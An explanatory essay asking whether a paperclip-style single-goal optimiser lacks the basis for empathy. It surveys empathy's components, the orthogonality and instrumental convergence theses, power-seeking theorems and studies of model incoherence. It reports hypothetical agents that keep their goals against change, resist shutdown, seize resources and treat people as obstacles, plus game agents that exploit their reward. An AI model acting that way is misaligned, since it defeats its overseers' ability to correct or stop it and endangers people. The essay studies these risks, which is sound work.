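# Could an optimiser with a single goal lack the basis for empathy?

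## What is being asked, and what the words mean

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical artificial agent whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as it can. Philosophers and AI risk researchers use it as a stock example of a machine that could outthink people and still care nothing for them. It is a kind of single-goal optimiser, an agent that chooses whichever action it expects to score highest on one fixed objective. Such an agent seems to lack empathy. A stronger claim is that it lacks the cognitive basis for empathy, meaning whatever a mind needs to be capable of empathy. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "empathy" means, and people who write about artificial agents use the word for quite different things.

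### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that a superintelligence need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as manufacturing paperclips, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. He wrote that this might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal system. The machine could turn first the earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

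Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. By this definition, the paperclip maximiser in his example handles people better than people do. He thinks a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity is just as possible. That machine also has a single goal, so having only one goal cannot by itself explain why the paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people.

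Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk whose essays shaped much of this debate, gives a more exact definition in *Paperclip maximizer*. His agent values an outcome in proportion to T, the total number of seconds that all paperclips last over the lifetime of the universe, so ten paperclips that last a hundred seconds each count as much as a hundred that last ten. For each action a that it has evaluated, the agent estimates E[T | a], the value of T it expects if it does a, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. T does not include anyone's pain or pleasure. Yudkowsky therefore writes that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and it treats a human body as matter with other possible uses.

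LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* reports that Yudkowsky has since said he meant the story to be about a machine whose developers aim at one goal but whose internal processes settle on another, which nobody chose and which looks arbitrary to humans. Readers often take it to be about a foolish instruction instead, in which somebody told the machine to make paperclips and it obeyed too well. A reader's comment on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* adds that "paperclips" stands in for any goal that is not very close to what humans prefer. How the machine got its goal matters here because a machine that picked up its goal during training also picked up other things, possibly including a good deal about people, while a machine programmed from a blank page would have no such history.

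The paperclip maximiser's objective contains no term for anyone's welfare. The agent is still intelligent and, on Bostrom's definition, socially skilled. Yudkowsky's definition leaves almost everything else open, including how the agent predicts what people will do, what its internal states are like, and whether anything in it changes when somebody nearby is hurt.

### Three things called empathy

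The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, writers mostly used "sympathy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*. Researchers have since used "empathy" for a range of abilities and reactions. Three of them matter for artificial agents, and one ordinary case can distinguish them.

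Suppose a woman has hurt her back and does not want anyone at work to know. She smiles through a meeting, stays on her feet while the others sit, and makes an excuse when someone asks for help with some boxes. A man across the table is watching her.

He may work out that she is in pain and wants to hide it. This is *cognitive empathy*, which means working out what another believes, wants or feels. Psychologists also call it theory of mind or mentalising. The definition allows any method, so he might imagine standing as she does or remember a leaflet about back injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cautions that the term can therefore mislead, because many people reserve "empathy" for knowing another's state somehow from the inside.

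He may also wince, or feel his own back tighten. This is *affective sharing*, which means entering a state like another's because the other is in it. It can happen with very little understanding. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying probably does not distinguish the other's distress from its own, and psychologists call this emotional contagion. The Stanford entry reserves the term "proper empathy" for cases where the person knows the feeling concerns somebody else.

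Finally, he may move the boxes himself, without drawing attention to her, because he wants to spare her the pain. This is *concern*, which means giving weight to another's welfare in one's choices for its own sake, with or without feeling. He might instead move them only because he needs her to meet a deadline that she would miss if she were injured. That would look the same to an observer, but it would not be concern, because her comfort would have only instrumental value for him, that is, value as a means to something else.

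Concern and affective sharing can each occur without the other. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calmly recognising that someone is in need may be enough for concern, even without a matching feeling. The man's wince, on the other hand, might lead him to leave the room because watching her is unpleasant. Psychologists call that reaction personal distress, and it is directed at his own discomfort.

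In everyday life, people rarely notice the distinctions between the components of empathy. In *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021) prompted 246 adults in the United States seven times a day for a week and asked about any recent occasion for empathy. When participants reported feeling empathy, the three components the researchers asked about (emotion sharing, perspective taking and compassion) typically occurred together. Participants had read the researchers' definitions beforehand, which may have influenced their self-reports. Even if the reports are accurate, they explain only why one word seems sufficient for all three in humans. They are not evidence that the three would occur together in an agent built differently.

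### How different authors use the word

Much of the apparent disagreement about machines and empathy comes from vocabulary. Yudkowsky uses "empathy" for a method of prediction, in which a brain makes itself behave like another brain and observes the result. He uses "sympathy" for one person hurting because another hurts. In *Against empathy-by-default*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead reserves "empathy" for kindly motivation. He points out that people don't usually see someone as empathetic if he imagines his way into a victim's mind in order to capture and torture her more effectively. He calls the imagining alone "empathetic simulation", and he thinks it can accompany any motive or none.

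Psychologists tend to treat empathy as having several components. *Empathy at the Gates*, an article on empathy's place in moral decisions, lists affective, cognitive and motivational ones. It also notes that well-known critics of empathy often mean only the affective component, and consider compassion separate and better. In *Towards Empathetic Planning*, a computer science paper, Shvo and McIlraith (2019) define empathy as understanding and sharing another's thoughts and feelings, but the system they design deals only with the understanding. They list benevolence as a further property that an assistive agent should have, and warn that empathy can also be used to manipulate.

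| Author | What "empathy" means | Nearest of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Predicting another mind by making one's own behave like it | Cognitive empathy, by one particular method |
| Byrnes | Kindly motivation towards another | Concern |
| Stanford Encyclopedia ("proper empathy") | Re-enacting another's state while aware that it is the other's | Affective sharing, sometimes with cognitive empathy |
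| Many psychologists | A compound of sharing, perspective taking and compassion | All three |
| Critics of empathy in psychology and philosophy | Feeling what another feels | Affective sharing |
| Shvo and McIlraith, in their planning system | Reasoning from another's beliefs and feelings | Cognitive empathy |

So the sentence "a paperclip maximiser has no empathy" means different things to different authors. In Byrnes's sense, it follows directly from the agent's goal and leaves open how well the agent understands people. In Yudkowsky's sense, it means the agent predicts people in some way other than imitating them internally, which is a claim about engineering.

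### Two readings of "lacks the cognitive basis"

The phrase "lacks the cognitive basis for empathy" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the agent cannot represent other minds. To such an agent, the woman in the meeting is an object that moves and makes sounds, and it cannot conceive that she is hiding something. This is a failure of representation. The phrase can also mean that the agent represents her pain and her wish to hide it quite accurately, but feels nothing in response and gives her pain no weight in what it does next except where it affects the objective. This is a failure of response.

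The two failures have different remedies. An agent that fails to represent minds might learn to do so as it became more capable. If an agent already represents minds well but does not respond to them, more capability of the same kind might only help it use people more efficiently. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser is an agent of the second kind, since he holds that an agent could predict people without feeling anything for them.

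Understanding and concern can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Has concern | Has no concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the other** | A friend who sees the hidden pain and quietly takes the boxes | A captor who imagines his prisoner's thoughts in order to hold her |
| **Does not understand the other** | A well-meaning planner that sends a woman with a terror of crowds onto a packed bus | A chess computer |

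The captor is adapted from Byrnes's example. The bus comes from Shvo and McIlraith, who imagine a commuter with panic disorder and agoraphobia. A program that minimises time and cost would put her on public transport, a plan she could not carry out. A program that contained no representation of her fear would make the same mistake, however much weight it gave her welfare. A program that did represent the fear, and knew of an empty bus on a similar route, could suggest that bus. The chess computer can be Deep Blue, which Bostrom mentions as clever within one narrow domain. It had no need to represent its opponent's feelings, and nothing in it could have valued them.

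All four cases are easy to imagine, but that doesn't show how common each would be, or whether an agent could stay in one cell while its abilities grew. Understanding is also a matter of degree. Shvo and McIlraith define it relative to a task. A helper understands a person well enough for the task if, reasoning only from what it takes her beliefs and abilities to be, it finds exactly the best plans she would find for herself. By this definition, a helper could understand her well enough to help with her journey to work but not with a bereavement.

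Real people don't fit the cells neatly either. According to *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, some researchers have proposed that autistic people struggle with cognitive but not affective empathy, and that psychopathy shows the opposite pattern. But *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool many earlier results) that found significant deficits of both kinds in psychopathy, somewhat larger for affective empathy.

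### The parts of a learning machine

Arguments about empathy in artificial agents also rely on a few terms from machine learning.

A *world model* is the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. An agent with a good model of the woman in the meeting would predict that she will refuse a low chair. The agent can make this prediction without judging whether her discomfort is good or bad.

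In *reinforcement learning*, training makes actions more likely when they earn reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. An agent can experience the rewards of only a small share of the situations it might meet, so many designs include a *learned reward model*, which uses past rewards to estimate how good a situation is, including situations the agent has only imagined while planning. Beren Millidge, a researcher whom Byrnes quotes at length, thinks mammalian brains work in roughly this way, with much of the cortex building the world model. He and Byrnes disagree about whether such a design would make an agent care about others by default.

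Yudkowsky's maximiser does not need a learned reward model. Its objective is a formula, and it needs only a world model good enough to estimate the count. The systems that companies now deploy are built differently. A *large language model* is a network that learns to predict human-written text and usually goes through further training to act as an assistant. In the first stage, *pretraining*, developers show the network a very large body of mostly human text, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its guesses about what comes next. Later stages often include reinforcement learning, with rewards that may depend on human ratings or on a mechanical check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers choose the text and the rewards but do not write a goal into the network directly, so they have to find out what it ends up pursuing, if it pursues anything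 consistently.

### The three questions

One question is whether a single-goal optimiser would treat people only as resources. This is a question about concern, meaning whether an agent whose objective does not mention people could see anything about them as having more than instrumental value. It also includes what such an agent would do with people who are useful to it or in its way.

Another question is whether empathy needs a minimum of cognitive complexity, in which case some agents may be too simple for it. The answer may differ between the components of empathy, since a newborn's contagious crying seems to require a much less complex mind than working out that a colleague is hiding her pain.

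The remaining question is whether capable systems that learn from human data would model human preferences whatever their goal. Representing what people want would help a network predict what they write, but those representations might not influence what the system itself pursues.

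## What it is to have a single goal, and whether intelligence would change it

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclip-seconds. The rule would work just as well with any other measure of how good an outcome is. Decision theorists call the general rule expected-utility maximisation. A *utility function* U assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the expected utility of an action a is

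EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose U counts paperclips, and the agent can have 100 for certain or an even chance of 300 or nothing. It takes the gamble, because 0.5 × 300 = 150, which is more than 100. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that in decision theory this rule is a standard for how people ought to choose, and that people often don't meet it. AI researchers have traditionally used it as a design for machines.

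### One objective can hold many things

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that makes "single goal" a much weaker description than it sounds. They considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each, and they put four conditions on its preferences:

- Completeness: it can compare any two lotteries.
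- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing.

Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

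To assign utilities, we give the best outcome the value 1 and the worst the value 0. For any outcome in between, we find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and taking a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility. A woman who cares about her children, her garden and the survival of whales still has one number for each outcome, as long as her trade-offs are consistent.

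Having a single objective rules out very little. U = 0.7 × paperclips + 0.3 × human welfare is a single objective, and an agent that maximises it is as much a single-goal optimiser as Yudkowsky's. This agent also has concern for people, since it values their welfare for its own sake, but that concern may not help them much. If a plan adds ten units of paperclips and reduces human welfare by twenty units, U changes by 7 − 6 = +1, and the agent goes ahead. How people fare depends on whether the objective includes their welfare and how much weight it gives that welfare relative to everything else.

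A harder case is a machine that feels nothing and whose only goal is human welfare. It would work out that the woman in the meeting has hurt her back and get the boxes moved without embarrassing her. It has cognitive empathy and concern but no affective sharing. Yudkowsky thinks such a machine is possible. In his account, human sympathy is a shortcut that evolution happened to find. Brains that already predicted others by imitating them needed only a small change to wince when others winced, whereas a general desire that relatives get what they want would have required a definition of wanting. A programmer doesn't have to take the same shortcut. Yudkowsky regards sympathy as one way to make a machine benevolent, and probably not the most reliable.

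Someone might object that this machine cares about welfare and not about people. If its objective adds up everyone's welfare, it would let one woman suffer whenever that raised the total, and it would replace her with somebody more cheerful. I think this is a real concern about total welfare as an objective, but it applies equally to a warm-hearted human who adds up welfare in the same way, so the machine's lack of feeling isn't the cause.

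### The dispute over whether one number is enough

The theorem concerns preferences that already exist. It doesn't address whether training on a single number could produce a capable agent, or whether anyone should try. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, including social intelligence and language, can arise from maximising a scalar reward, which is one number at each moment. In their example, an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a corporation.

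Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, find this agent strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser. The similarity extends to how it would deal with people. If Silver and his co-authors are right, an agent could learn to understand and persuade people from a reward that makes no reference to them, and it would treat them as a means of getting pebbles.

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose a factory can follow one of three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on output and worker safety. With weight w on output and 1 − w on safety, the plans' totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan, although many people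 would pick it.

This is an argument against weighted sums, but the balanced plan does maximise a single number. An agent that scores each plan by the lower of its two values gives the third plan 4 and the others 0. Vamplew and colleagues describe their preferred agent as maximising a measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs. Their other example, a *lexicographic* ordering, is a real exception. One objective takes absolute priority and the next matters only to break ties, as when no quantity of paperclips could justify a human death. In general, no single number can represent such an ordering, and it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. It is also awkward in practice, because almost anything a factory does slightly changes someone's chance of dying, so the agent would hardly ever consider paperclips.

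Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive fitness alone, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, safety and company through partly separate systems. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. One region at the front of the brain may represent different rewards on something like a common scale, but their relative values shift with context, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. A defender of the single utility function could reply that hunger is part of the outcome being valued. This works in theory, but it makes the function so complicated that it no longer explains much about how the animal works.

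Neither side's position settles whether an agent has concern. An agent with separate scores for output, energy use and speed has three objectives, but none of them covers anyone's welfare. Multiple objectives might help reveal the gap. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory. A system that scores animal safety separately, and has never had to trade it against production, can detect its own uncertainty and call a human or shut down. But this works only because somebody thought to include animal safety.

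### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a highly intelligent agent need not add people to an objective that leaves them out. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

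The "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people use this modest claim to support a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. That complaint seems right to me, because a brilliant sand-counter could be possible even if people rarely or never built one.

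Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom argues that even if it is, the man could still plan brilliantly. He argues likewise that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

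Such an agent would also have a reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to replace its goal with human welfare could evaluate the switch only by its current goal. It would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them, so it would decline. Bostrom lists exceptions. An agent whose partners can inspect its goals might make honouring its commitments a final goal, because they would not deal with it otherwise. Another might have started with a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

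### Could an intelligent agent think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis looks plausible only because "intelligence" has been given a narrow meaning. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out, like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
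3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but in different senses of "intelligence". They say readers take the first to mean general intelligence, a mind like ours with more of everything, and the second to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

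Müller and Cannon then test the argument using each meaning of "intelligence" throughout. Humans can reflect on their goals, and somebody brought up to count sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A general superintelligence should be able to do the same. The second premise would then hold only if such an agent could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them as a result, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon find none of these credible, because humans do sometimes question their goals, change them and act on the new ones. With instrumental intelligence, the second premise holds but the first is doubtful. Chess programs already surpass humans at a given goal, but they have no information about anything beyond the board, and it is unclear what would lead them to go beyond it. A system that could cope with the whole world would presumably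 have to understand other agents and their intentions, including their ethical reflection.

Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that this misreads the thesis. Bostrom claims that intelligence is independent of *final goals*, which allows for a superintelligence that excels at moral reasoning and writes first-rate ethics papers. It might have every ability needed to reconsider its goal but no motive to, since changing the goal would usually mean achieving less of its current one. This is the agent in Müller and Cannon's list that can reflect but would not.

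Humans can reflect on their goals and often do, which still needs explaining. Dung suggests comparing the optimiser's goal to basic human drives, since people don't revise their need to eat or breathe. I find this a bit weak, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. Müller and Cannon's own remark that people often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another suggests a better answer. A man who gives up a cruel but profitable trade probably already cared about something besides money. The pure paperclip maximiser has no second goal from which to criticise the first. Dung's reply therefore works well for an agent with one precise, fixed objective, but less well for one with several half-formed aims, because reflection might change which aim takes priority. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are, and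 an agent that acquired its aims in training could be in a similar position.

Dung also considers an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. If moral truths exist, if a superintelligence could know them, and if anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it, then it seems that a superintelligence must be moral. These assumptions are not outlandish. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent towards the view that moral judgement motivates. But Dung points out that the second view concerns what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, a philosopher who holds this view will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion does not make the machine any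 less dangerous.

### Whether the abilities and the goals are learned together

The philosopher Peter Railton raises a different problem, which I think Dung's first reply doesn't answer. In a 2020 chapter that Dung quotes, Railton suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and to ethically relevant features may have a common basis. He draws partly on cognitive deficits in people with psychopathy. If he is right, a system that became generally intelligent would by default become responsive to ethics too, and nobody could easily remove this without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

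Railton's claim is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he is describing what usually happens and Bostrom what is possible. Dung concedes that the claim conflicts with the thesis in spirit. His main reply is again that moral understanding does not bring moral motivation, because a consideration can move an agent only if it serves goals the agent already has. But Railton is describing how an agent develops, and before training there may be no settled goals for a consideration to serve. If goals and abilities form together, the fact that a fully trained agent would protect its goals doesn't tell us which goals it would have.

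Dung argues that to undermine orthogonality, a critic has to show that certain final goals are a precondition for having or learning certain abilities. He thinks current AI research suggests they are not. Under reinforcement learning, engineers can choose almost any reward function (the rule that assigns reward) and train a system to become excellent at maximising it. Some systems trained on video games have become skilled at pursuing a silly goal, scoring by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game as intended.

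These examples show that a narrow skill doesn't need a sensible goal. Railton's claim is about general intelligence, and a game-playing program may never encounter the features of the world that he thinks require ethical sensitivity. Dung leaves open whether a wide range of rewards could produce the ability to solve complex real-world problems. He also notes that his argument may not extend beyond reinforcement learning. This is a large reservation because a large language model acquires much of its knowledge in pretraining, before it receives any reward. Railton's hypothesis therefore remains untested for general intelligence, though he would still need to show that the shared root produces motivation as well as understanding.

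### Are real systems single-goal optimisers?

Dung's argument also assumes that the reward function determines what a trained system pursues. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner disputes this, arguing that a network trained with reward can learn to act well without representing or pursuing reward. A commenter on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, mentions a program that learned to move right in a platform game instead of pursuing the coin. Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about evolution, which selects for reproduction but produces animals that need not represent reproduction as a goal. So an engineer cannot infer an agent's concern, or its lack of concern, from the reward that trained it.

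A trained system might not pursue any one thing consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, observed that stories like the paperclip maximiser assume "supercoherence", the narrow and consistent pursuit of one goal. Humans are clever and also, in his phrase, "a hot mess". In his survey of 15 people, four together listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could account for their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

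A commenter on RobertM's post objected that the instructions mixed up having one simple aim with not working against oneself, and that a thermostat comes out as more coherent than Google because of the first. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports the objection, because someone with fifty interests that fit together is coherent in their sense, however messy her life looks from outside.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinion with measurement. They gave AI models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

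Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The measure *error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, where all the error is consistent, to 1, where none of it is.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, questions about a model's attitude to things like being shut down, and 500 programming problems that automatic tests could mark. On all of them, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning could simply indicate a harder question, so they also split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy hardly differed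 between the halves, but the longer attempts were substantially more incoherent. This comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a long chain of reasoning makes more of the answers look plausible, whichever model produces it.

Size had no such consistent effect. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. This task is close to a pure case of pursuing a single goal. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

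The implications for goals are disputed. RobertM asks readers to imagine a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, although it almost always hits its target. On the programming tasks, too, a model can score as more incoherent because it succeeds more often. If a model passes a single test in a fraction p of its attempts, the formula gives a total error of 1 − p and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that passes 27 times in 30 scores 0.9, and one that never passes scores 0. In their replies, the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They maintained that the link between incoherence and longer tasks is robust, and that a wrong goal that varies between attempts is less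 dangerous than one that persists.

So the results are some evidence that the language models of summer 2025, when Hägele and colleagues did the research, were not relentlessly pursuing one hidden goal. They don't show what any of these models valued, because the method needs a known right answer and cannot easily measure open-ended goals. Inconsistency also doesn't make an agent kind, so a system that loses track of its goal while running a power station may still have no concern for the people living nearby.

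Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for bad goals that developers train into a model. Such a model may hit its training target more and more reliably, so that the remaining error comes from the target itself. They worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as models improve. A company that trained a very capable system on sales figures alone might then get something close to a single-goal optimiser, whose objective included nothing about how customers fared.

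## Whether the optimiser would treat people only as resources

A system that pursued sales figures and nothing else would still have a great many dealings with people. It would learn what customers like and keep them content for as long as they went on buying. The argument that such an agent treats people only as resources has four premises:

1. The agent's objective contains no term for anyone's welfare.
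2. People, and the land, energy and materials they live on, can help or hinder the objective.
3. The agent is able to act on this.
4. Nothing else restrains it.

The conclusion is that the agent treats people well whenever that raises its expected score, and badly whenever that raises it more.

If the objective leaves out welfare, then by the definition of a single-goal optimiser, welfare can matter to the agent only as a means to its goal. A paperclip maximiser running on an old laptop would value people no more than a superintelligent one would, but nobody would have reason to fear it. What happens to people depends on the remaining factual premises about what the agent would gain from harming them, how capable it is, and which laws, locks or threats it faces.

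### Material, tool, obstacle, rival and trading partner

Suppose a paperclip maximiser runs a wire mill at the edge of a town. The townspeople can matter to it in at least five ways.

| People as | In the mill town | What might change their treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Their houses stand on iron ore | Cheaper ore somewhere else |
| Tool | They tend the machines | A robot that does the work for less |
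| Obstacle | They live where a new road would go | A good route around them |
| Rival | They need the same electricity, and could switch the mill off | Losing the power to do so |
| Trading partner | They sell it scrap metal | A safe way to take the scrap |

The word "resource" fits people the optimiser can use as tools better than it fits obstacles or rivals. The optimiser has a reason to maintain its tools. Obstacles and rivals have negative instrumental value, so it does better if they are gone, and they could be worse off than people it merely exploits.

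The word also recalls Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or others, merely as a means. The principle allows ordinary uses of people, such as buying bread from a baker who is free to refuse. On one common reading, we treat a person *merely* as a means when we involve her in a plan she could not agree to, typically through force or deceit. A mill that pays honestly for scrap passes this test. On another reading, the test is the mill's attitude, and it fails even while it pays, because it would have robbed the seller if robbery had served it better. A resident who dies because the road went through her house is a different case, since the mill had no use for her at all.

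### Would most goals lead to conflict with people?

The paperclip maximiser seeks matter because of its particular goal, since more iron always lets it make more paperclips. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the more general argument that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means. Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. He listed these means as self-preservation, keeping one's goal, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. A machine that only calculates digits of pi could calculate more of them if it stayed switched on and had more computers. People could switch it off, and they are made of matter that it could turn into computers.

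In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a theorem covering part of this. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified environments made up of states, where each action determines the probabilities of the next state. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to being switched off for good, and the other leads to a corridor from which the agent can reach any of three rooms and stay there. If the rewards for these four end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the corridor is the better choice for three quarters of the possible reward functions.

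Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available. Many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed have these symmetries. When the agent maximises its average reward, most reward functions in such environments also make it optimal to head for larger sets of possible end states. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has anything like a human desire for power. It also doesn't involve people, and it counts reward functions without predicting which one a developer would choose. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

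The original theorem covers only agents that act optimally, which no real system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

### Gallow's objections

Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, thinks this conflates the claim that resources, technology and so on would be valuable for the agent to *have* with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to *pursue* them. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their projects, yet few of them try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Similarly,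 it would be irrational for a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible to stockpile resources on the way to the shop. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be trivial for a superintelligence. But a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't infer those desires from the agent's intelligence.

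Gallow then asks what we could predict about an agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random. We assign each way the world might go a number for how well it satisfies her. We expect no world to satisfy her better than any other, and learning one number doesn't help us predict the others. Under these assumptions, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more acts, she can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

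Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act is certain to produce one world, its expected utility is a single random number, which may be very high or very low. If an act is equally likely to produce any of four worlds, its expected utility is the average of four such numbers, so it usually falls nearer the middle and is less often the highest. With normally distributed desires, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain act and 0.5 for the even four-way split. This bias doesn't obviously favour technology or self-improvement, because their results are hard to predict.

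Sia also leans towards choices that allow further choices. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With five prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits. This is close to what happens in the corridor example. But Gallow denies that having more choices amounts to self-preservation or power. The same bias can lead Sia to play Russian roulette if the safe option ends the game and surviving a round brings another round and another decision.

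Sia's remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between two outcomes if she keeps her present desires, but is committed to one outcome if she changes them. She then compares the better of the first two options with the third. If the values she places on all three are drawn at random from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow thinks this mechanism is general enough to apply in many other decisions.

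He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion. Sia might be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, but still unlikely to do either. The model is not very reassuring, however, because he also proves that in a realistic decision among n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen. If wiping people out is one of three options, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. With ten options the minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent, though the actual figure could be far higher.

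His objections apply to predictions about an agent whose goal we don't know, so they are much weaker against Yudkowsky's maximiser, which has a known goal. More matter and a longer life raise its score directly, so whether it pursues them in a given way depends only on whether the gain outweighs the loss. The milk-fetching machine is much less dangerous because its task is small and soon over. It would still give no weight to the pedestrians in its way, and would go around them only if hitting them caused a delay.

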